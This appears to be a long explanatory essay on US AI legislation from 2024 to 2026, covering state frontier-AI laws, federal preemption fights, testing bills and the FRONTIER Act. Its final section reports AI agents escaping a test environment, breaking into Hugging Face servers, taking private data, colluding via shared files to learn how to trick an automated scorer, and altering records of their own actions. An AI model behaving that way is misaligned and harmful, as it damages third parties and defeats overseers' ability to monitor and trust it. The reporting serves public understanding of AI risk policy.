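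Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on September 29. He wrote that it could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest models, since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when their uses were harmless. The drug-discovery software supported his point about small models, but this was an argument for covering more models, and Newsom's approach would have reached far more companies than Wiener's. Newsom also wrote that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and the next year he signed a milder law, SB 53. Overriding the veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, and California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than four decades.

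### The House task force

House leaders appointed a task force in February 2024, with twelve members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led it. Its report came out on December 17 and covered 15 subjects, including privacy and the government's use of AI. All 24 members endorsed it, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*.

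They could agree partly because the report committed them to little. Axios' *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024) described broad principles and noted that Republicans wanted a hands-off approach. Obernolte defended the caution, saying it would be "foolish to assume that we know enough about AI" to settle the matter in one big bill. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, quoted him with approval. His argument was reasonable given the evidence in 2024, but it was not a reason against at least requiring the largest developers to report their test results, which would have helped Congress learn about AI.

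By then Trump had won the presidency and Republicans had won both chambers. NOTUS reported that it was unclear whether any of the recommendations would become law under him. The old Congress ended on January 3, 2025, and its unfinished bills lapsed. The Senate filibuster played no direct part, because no proposal to license frontier models had reached a committee vote.

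## 2025: the Senate rejects a freeze on state AI laws, and states pass their own

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states for ten years from regulating AI. House Republicans put the freeze in their main tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which passed the House in May. States could not have enforced laws regulating AI, though they could still have enforced their criminal codes and any laws that made AI easier to deploy. The freeze came with no federal rules for AI companies. LawAI, a legal research group, later wrote that it would have virtually eliminated state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing."

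### How the freeze lost 99 to 1

Republicans had 53 senators, too few to end a filibuster, so they used budget reconciliation. The Byrd Rule bars provisions from a reconciliation bill if they are mainly about something other than the budget, so Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a funding condition. States that wanted more money from BEAD, the federal broadband program, would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted this, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

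The rewrite satisfied the rule but gave senators new reasons to object. The bill added $500 million to the broadband program, but the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the wording probably put all $42.5 billion at risk. Its report, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, also notes that the Senate text dropped the exemption for criminal laws. Utah had recently extended its law on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images, and the freeze might have displaced that law.

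Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the freeze was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and that two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, backed it. In *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats counted 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation among the freeze's opponents. Some Republican senators also thought their own states already had valuable AI laws, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

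Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the Republican sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, worried about how the freeze would affect state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some of those laws. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) recounts that news of the deal came out on June 30, and that by the end of the day she was leading the effort to remove the freeze altogether. Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, quotes her as saying that the compromise could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She wanted states to remain free to act until Congress had passed her bill and a privacy law.

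Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the freeze. The amendment passed 99 to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1, with only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voting no. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50.

The margin overstates how broad the opposition was. Cruz had urged the Senate to remove the freeze once the deal collapsed, so its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the freeze, concedes that near-unanimous Senate opposition to blocking state AI laws was not the reason it failed. Republicans could lose only three of their votes on the bill, so a few determined objectors were enough to defeat the freeze.

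Some of the objections were constitutional. Hung (2026) examines the anti-commandeering doctrine and the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government. Under the doctrine, Congress can regulate companies directly and override state laws that conflict with its rules, but it cannot order state legislatures to pass or not pass laws. A freeze without any federal rules looks a lot like such an order. Cruz's version partly avoided this problem by making the freeze a condition of funding, which is why the amount of money at stake mattered.

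Catastrophic risk played little part in the Senate debate. Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and Blackburn defended those on children and musicians. The vote therefore doesn't support the claim that lawmakers act once they are shown a danger from frontier models. But it left states free to pass laws on those models, and three states soon did so.

### The defense bill and Executive Order 14365

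In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. Preemption would need 60 votes in the Senate because the bill was outside the reconciliation process, and Senators Blackburn and Josh Hawley still opposed it. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it (Reason, 2025).

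President Trump turned to executive action on December 11. His order, White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14365, instructed federal officials to do several things:

- The Attorney General would create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they regulate commerce in other states.
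- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws would lose access to part of their broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies would consider making their own grants depend on a state not passing or not enforcing such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state ones.
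- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make a model alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers would draft a federal law to preempt state ones, leaving alone state laws on child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI.

Exempting the child safety laws removed one of the objections that had defeated the freeze in July. But Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argued that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the authority to cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The commission asked for comments on its theory in July 2026. By the end of November, neither that theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling that settled the question.

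Even so, the threat of a lawsuit may have had some effect in Colorado. The state's AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The order criticized the act by name, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 189, which relies mostly on telling people when AI is involved. EPIC complained that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. Colorado might well have retreated even without the legal pressure, since Polis had signed the original act with misgivings and the legislature had already delayed it. The 2024 act also covered ordinary business software, so Colorado's decision is weak evidence of whether a state would abandon a law on frontier models.

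### One national rule or fifty

The main argument for preemption is that complying with many different state laws is expensive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), from a trade group for technology companies, counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. A company might have to build different versions of a product for different states, or avoid some states. Startups would find this hardest, since they have few lawyers.

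CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. It starts with the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast that AI will make the economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035. It attributes all of that growth to preemption and counts 17.3 percent of it as tax revenue, which comes to $561 billion over ten years. The remaining $39 billion comes from cheaper federal contracts, on the assumption that uniform rules would lead contractors to use AI 20 percent more.

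This calculation assumes that AI would add nothing to economic growth for a decade if states kept their laws. Penn Wharton forecast the effects of AI but made no such claim about state laws. If those laws held back a tenth of that growth, which would still be a lot, removing them would raise about $56 billion in tax revenue. CCIA's chief economist, Wagener, has also published a much lower estimate of up to $269 billion for the same policy.

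Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output because of its 2024 act. Nobody can check the projection against actual results, because Colorado replaced the act before it took effect.

The cost argument is much weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general. CCIA's count uses a list last updated in July 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier law. Most of the duties in the frontier laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the laws hardly affect startups. They are also largely copies of one another. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that together they amount to a national standard in practice. The Center for American Progress says technology companies helped create the patchwork of state laws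 they complain about by opposing federal privacy bills that would have replaced it.

Defenders of state laws say states can act faster. California passed a frontier law within a year of its governor's veto of SB 1047, while Congress passed none. States can also try different rules, which lets Congress copy the ones that work. Part of the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 came almost word for word from California's law, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026).

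Opponents of state laws reply that this kind of experiment affects people outside the state. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule on training also affects Texans, who did not elect California's legislators. California accepts a version of this argument for its own cities and counties, since its frontier law overrides any new local rule on how developers manage catastrophic risk. The law also gives way to federal law where Congress has preempted it.

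The argument that preemption would leave nothing in place defeated the freeze, but it doesn't apply to a federal law that replaces state rules with its own. Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, thinks it would be reasonable to trade state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports for strong federal rules on the same subjects. He opposed the June draft because it would have displaced far more, including future laws on dangers nobody has identified yet. Floor preemption, which Representative Trahan proposed for the FRONTIER Act in November 2026, would keep state laws that are stronger than the federal one.

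A single federal rule would be better for frontier models if it were at least as strict as the state rules it replaced. But preemption is what AI companies most want from Congress. If Congress granted it before passing safety rules, the companies would have much less reason to accept those rules.

### The state frontier laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first state law on frontier models, on September 29, 2025. In *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law firm Goodwin describes the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 has no general duty to take reasonable care, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit. Anthropic supported it. The technology trade groups CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless amended, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

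The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the FRONTIER Act and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Its main duties are:

- **A safety framework.** A large developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally, and must follow it.
- **Reports on each model.** Before or at release, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.
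- **Reports to the state.** It must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use.
- **Incident reports.** Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger.
- **Honesty.** Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
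- **Whistleblowers.** Developers may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation.

Most of these duties concern information. A developer that finds its framework too demanding can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's computers, that would generally count only if someone was injured, the damage reached the catastrophic level, or the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk.

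New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, eight days after Trump's order, but complained that its obligations were too broad and vague. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had already negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. She signed the amendments in March 2026. The final act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers must also tell the office who owns them, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

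Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). LegiScan classes the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan (*IL SB0315*, 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
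| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Power to write further rules | Very limited | Yes | None stated |
| Ownership or business filings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |

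Two California measures from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who check AI developers. As first drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Virginia took a smaller step in 2026 by ordering a study of licensed verification bodies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

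### What states can and cannot enforce

A state can require a developer to publish documents and report incidents, and can sue it for lying or for breaking its own published promises. These duties have effects well outside the state, since anyone can read a framework that a company publishes for California. But the largest developers have billions in revenue, so a $1 million fine matters to them mainly because of the bad publicity.

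States have much less control over the quality of what companies publish. xAI complies with California's law by publishing a brief framework in general terms, according to Bullock, and the state has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. New York's new office could write stricter rules, but it would be a financial regulator supervising software companies that are mostly in California, and the companies might challenge its authority in court.

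Audits in Illinois may have a similar problem. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which barely exist for frontier AI, and gives no agency explicit power to define them. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete to be the least trouble to their clients, restrained mainly by fear of later lawsuits. A federal licensing system could set minimum standards and remove bad auditors, but only if the administration wanted it to.

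No state law requires a developer to get government permission before releasing a frontier model. States also lack the classified information and specialist laboratories needed to test models for some of the most serious risks, such as help with nuclear weapons. Only the federal government could run such tests at scale.

### A federal testing bill without a vote

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a much stronger bill in the U.S. Senate. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program for testing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it already has the staff and facilities for classified work. Its testers would try to break a model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would, and look for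 signs that the model could escape control, deceive its operators or help a foreign adversary build weapons.

A developer would have to take part in the tests and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A developer that refused could not legally release the model, even as a free download, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But a developer that cooperated could still release a model that did badly in the tests. The department would report the risks and recommend safeguards.

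The department would also have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would have to develop options for dealing with it, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) observed that the bill provided no new money, and predicted that a compulsory testing program would become full regulation. The first objection is serious, because the department would need expensive computers and experts whom AI companies also want to hire. The second describes what the sponsors intended, since they wanted to base permanent rules on the test results. A better criticism is that the bill defines its dangers too loosely. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any behavior contrary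 to a model's instructions, which would cover many ordinary software errors.

The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz. That same month, he had proposed letting AI companies seek exemptions from federal rules that got in their way. Blumenthal was the bill's only cosponsor, so no other Republican had publicly backed Hawley. The White House also wanted lighter regulation. The committee took no action in 2025, and as of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) still showed the referral as the latest step.

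Hawley and Blumenthal's bill stalled before it reached the point where a filibuster could block it. It was detailed and bipartisan, but most of the dangers it addressed were still predictions, and the committee chair wanted less regulation.

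## January to July 2026: a model's hacking ability leads to a full federal bill

In March 2026 the Trump administration still wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and to require very little of developers. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on March 20, three months after Trump told his advisers to draft a law to preempt state AI laws. It was a list of nonbinding recommendations, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* points out.

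The framework advised Congress to bar states from regulating how companies build AI models and from penalizing a developer for a crime that someone else commits with its model. States would keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws, their child protection laws, and control over where data centers go. The White House also opposed creating a federal body to write AI rules, preferring existing regulators and industry-led standards.

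The only recommendation that mentioned frontier models was that the national security agencies should have enough technical skill to understand what such models can do, and should plan for any dangers, partly by consulting the developers. A law that followed the framework closely would have overridden California's SB 53 without giving developers any federal duty concerning catastrophic risk.

### What Mythos changed

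On April 7, eighteen days after the framework came out, Anthropic alerted the administration to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release to the public, according to Steidler's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*. Mythos had found thousands of exploitable security flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Mythos on a simulated cyberattack of 32 steps. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt had a 30 percent chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker would have about a five in six chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. But ten attempts is a small sample, and a simulation can't show how the model would do against a company whose security staff notice the first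 failed attempt and respond.

This was still much stronger evidence than Congress had in 2024, when GPT-4 could exploit known flaws if given their published descriptions. It was also easier to check than a claim about biological weapons, because a software company can test whether a reported flaw is real. Nobody had to rely on Anthropic's word or on a forecast.

Bullock, the LawAI researcher, describes a remarkable shift after April, most visible among senior Trump officials. They had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and trying to preempt state safety laws. Now some talked about balancing innovation with safety, and even considered requiring developers to get a license before releasing a frontier model, much as drug companies need FDA approval. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was an exception, at least in public.

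Mythos's clearest effect in Congress was on Lori Trahan. Jay Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support an AI bill that preempted state laws, and Trahan wrote that the news of Mythos's abilities motivated her to join him. In an op-ed that her office summarized, she cited Mythos as a reason Congress could not wait for a crisis. In June she told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that Mythos had "demonstrated in an instant" how much risk comes with AI.

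This is fairly good evidence that a demonstration moves lawmakers, but the claim fits the officials better than it fits Trahan. She had wanted more oversight of technology companies for years, so she already thought rules were necessary. She seems to have accepted preemption in return for them because of Mythos. Obernolte had been working on a bill since before April, so Mythos can't be why he wanted one. Because of his months of work, a proposal was nearly ready when the alarm came, which is the third of the claim's five premises.

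### The June order and the Fable 5 restriction

The administration's first formal response was the executive order on voluntary testing that Trump signed at the beginning of June. The order put the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, in charge of a program to test how well new frontier models could carry out cyberattacks. It went further than the March framework, but it gave agencies no new power to act if they found a dangerous model.

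On June 12, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. The department was responding to a reported vulnerability, though people disagreed about how serious it was. To comply, Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality.

There is a reasonable case for what the government did. If officials believed the vulnerability was serious, they could not wait for Congress, and the June order gave them no power to compel a company to do anything. Export controls exist to keep dangerous technology away from foreign adversaries, who can reach a public model over the internet. The department also lifted the restriction before the end of the month. Bullock criticizes how the government acted but accepts that the decision may have been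 wise and that national security agencies should handle some of these risks.

Bullock objects to the method. The department seems to have been caught by surprise, and it used powers that Congress had designed for other purposes and that might not have held up in court. Anthropic got no due process. Bullock expects that without a law, officials will keep dealing with dangerous models one at a time, at their own discretion and with growing secrecy. A company whose access to its own market depends on such decisions has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the administration, regardless of how good its safeguards are.

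The argument for a statute applies even if the government was right about Fable 5. Congress could authorize the same restriction but require officials to state their reasons and give the company a hearing. The main drawback would be delay, which a law can limit by letting officials act first and hold the hearing afterward.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte and Trahan released their draft on June 4, eight days before the Fable 5 restriction. In a Bloomberg Government op-ed the same day, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argued that people's protection from AI should not depend on where they live, and that only a law written by both parties would survive a change of government.

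The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* had four parts, on frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Under the workforce part, for instance, employers planning a mass layoff would have had to say whether AI was a substantial factor. The part on frontier models would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, and to hire a licensed verification organization to review them twice a year. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, developers could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day.

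The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, would have run the system. Its budget would have risen from about $15 million to $100 million a year if Congress later appropriated the money.

In return, the draft would have overridden every state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan told Hendrix that she would accept preemption only alongside the strongest possible federal standard, and that states had to keep their power over how people use AI. She also insisted on an expiry date, because Congress had never had to review Section 230. The preemption and the main duties on developers would have expired after three years, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains.

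Tying the safety rules to the protection from state laws was clever, because companies that blocked renewal of the rules would also have lost the protection.

Two other Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two other Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, backed the draft, which made it look broadly supported. But neither Obernolte nor Trahan seemed to have their party leaders behind them. Within hours, the three Democrats who led their party's House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, including Ted Lieu, came out against the draft. The commission's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) called it inadequate to "the enormity of the moment."

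Many of the groups that most wanted AI regulation also opposed the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, had already been running ads against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, objected too. On June 17, Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and local branches of the progressive group Indivisible asked Trahan to reconsider, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

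Industry groups were generally friendlier. The Information Technology Industry Council praised the research and cybersecurity provisions in comments to Nextgov for *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. NetChoice supported the general effort but thought the audits could expose trade secrets. Mythos had led two members to agree on a text, but most organized groups still wanted the same things from an AI law as before.

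### Why build federal capacity early?

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone had proposed, but thought Congress should not pass it as written. He supports a federal law because AI might create extremely serious national security problems within ten years, and perhaps within two. The country may then need demanding rules, and only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional authority to run them. Because it can't hire experts and learn to regulate a new technology in a few days or months, he thinks it should start before it knows exactly which rules it will need.

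The nuclear regulator's quick response to Three Mile Island supports his argument. Rulemaking power would also let a federal agency set a minimum quality standard for safety frameworks, which states can't realistically do.

The obvious weakness is that an agency may not use the powers it gets. The draft would have placed the new system under Lutnick, who had shown little interest in AI safety. Bullock replies that the legal structure would still be there when a later incident or secretary created the will to use it. I think he is right about the powers but less convincing about the expertise, because an office that nobody leads seriously for three years will have trouble attracting the people he wants it to train.

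He had three main objections to the draft:

- It protected employees who reported a violation of federal law, which state laws mostly did already. An employee who reported a serious danger that broke no law would have had no protection.
- It did not make clear what would happen if a verification organization found a developer's safeguards inadequate. The developer could be fined for refusing to hire one, but perhaps not for ignoring its advice.
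- It would have displaced too many state laws.

Bullock cared most about the last objection, which depends on how courts would read the word "specifically." He expected them to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, a state law on chatbots for children might count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its model. A Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly be struck down.

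Trahan's office indicated that it might fix the first two problems. For the third, Bullock suggested that the federal law override only state rules on the subjects it covers.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, with Trahan and the same four colleagues as sponsors. It kept the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and left jobs, education and research to other bills. In the announcement from Trahan's office, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Houchin mentioned that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. The incident gave the sponsors a new argument, but most of the bill's main ideas were already in the June draft.

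| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who must hire a verification organization | Every large developer | Only very large developers |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Official in charge | Director of CAISI | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
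| Emergency orders | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating AI development | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Expiry | Three years | None |

The bill sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the one below:

- A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each model it releases and notify the government of serious incidents.
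- A large frontier developer must also register with the government, publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and report regularly on the risks from models it uses internally.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It must hire a verification organization to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

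The annual auditor mainly checks whether a company did what it promised in its framework. The verification organization judges whether those promises and the company's other safeguards are adequate. A model passes the organization's test if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so one with enormous expected benefits could pass despite a real chance of disaster.

The tiers also leave a gap. A company must meet both a spending condition and a revenue condition to leave the lowest tier, so one that has spent $20 billion on AI but earns less than $50 million stays there. A laboratory could therefore train a very powerful model for its own use and have few obligations to the government beyond incident reports.

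### How a developer would move through the duties

Suppose the FRONTIER Act has been law for several years, so that its first deadlines have passed, and take an imaginary company called Tern.

1. Tern starts training a model that will use 2 × 10^26 operations. It has earned $30 million in three years, so it is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model, it publishes a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. The report must include any risk assessments made under a safety framework, but Tern doesn't need a framework yet, so that part may be empty.

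2. Customers arrive. On the first day of one month, Tern's revenue over the past three years has passed $50 million and its AI spending has passed $1 billion. It now has 90 days to register, publish a framework and hire an auditor. The framework must say which capabilities Tern would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally.

3. Tern's engineers discover that someone has copied the model's weights. They have 72 hours to report the theft to the Under Secretary. If the theft posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Tern would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

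4. Tern passes $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and within 90 days it hires a verification organization. Six months later the organization reports that Tern's model gives too much help with cyberattacks, and recommends stronger safeguards. Tern has 14 days to answer in writing. The organization then has seven days to give its opinion of that answer, and the Under Secretary gets the whole exchange within 30 days of the original report.

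5. Tern promises a weak fix. The bill sets no fine for rejecting a recommendation, though it tells the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory. This answers Bullock's second objection only in part, since everything depends on those rules.

6. The organization concludes that the danger is now imminent. It must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may order Tern to restrict the model.

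Most violations in these steps carry the bill's daily fines. State attorneys general who sign up to receive the reports can also sue for them, but not while the federal Attorney General is pursuing the same violation. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue first and settle for a small sum.

The FRONTIER Act gives verification organizations broad immunity from lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. Few firms would take on the work otherwise, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But in Illinois, the fear of lawsuits is the main thing that would keep auditors honest. The federal bill relies instead on the Under Secretary to license only independent organizations and revoke the licenses of bad ones.

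### Emergency orders

The power to issue emergency orders is the bill's most important addition to the June draft, and it looks like a response to the Fable 5 episode. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

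The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. It would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, so even in the slowest case the Secretary would have about five days to replace it with a final one.

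A final order would require written findings and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. Before a final order, courts could review the case only on constitutional grounds. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

This gives a company more protection than Anthropic had in June. The company would know the reasons for the order, the conditions for lifting it and its expiry date. Congress would get a copy of the order within three days. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

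That last clause is limited because it applies only when the government acts because of imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines narrowly. An official could instead say that a model would help foreign spies, argue that the clause did not apply, and use export controls again. A court would then have to decide whether that was the official's real reason.

The bill also gives the final decision to one political appointee. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but may ignore the advice, and does not have to act when a verification organization reports an emergency. Under Lutnick, the likelier failure might well be that he doesn't issue an order when one is needed.

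### A narrower clause on state laws

The FRONTIER Act follows Bullock's advice on preemption fairly closely. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the three areas it covers: public information about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States would keep their general laws, rules on how people use AI, laws protecting children, and control over their own purchases.

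A state could not require an audit even from a frontier developer that is too small for the federal audit rule, so some companies would not have to be audited under either state or federal law. The word "new" is unclear, since a company and a state could disagree over whether it leaves existing duties in place.

Ted Lieu had praised Obernolte and Trahan in July for trying, but his office quoted him as saying that a ceiling on state laws needs "a very strong federal standard." By that measure, the sponsors gave up some useful provisions to shorten the bill. The FRONTIER Act has no protection for whistleblowers, and it provides no money for the new office apart from registration fees. It also drops the expiry date, which Trahan had called a way to force Congress to take up the issue again, so the limits on state laws would stay until Congress voted to remove them.

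## July to October 2026: AI agents break into real systems and Senate talks stall

When Erin Houchin spoke in July of an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment, she was referring to an incident at OpenAI, which had been testing how well several of its models could hack. The company gave many agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own, a set of security puzzles to solve inside a closed computer environment. Some of them got out by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran commands on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" when it took responsibility on July 21.

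### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test had 898 puzzles, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Agents stuck on the hardest ones began leaving messages for each other in a shared file system. OpenAI later asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they identified 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages and found that 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

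OpenAI first said the agents had been looking for the answers to the puzzles. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting them. Some agents also altered the records of their own actions. The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had reached an answer (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

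This was stronger evidence of danger than the simulated attack Mythos completed in the spring, because the target was a real company with its own security staff, and no person had told the agents to attack it. OpenAI also took about a week to find out. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any of its data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company worked out on July 20 that its agents were responsible.

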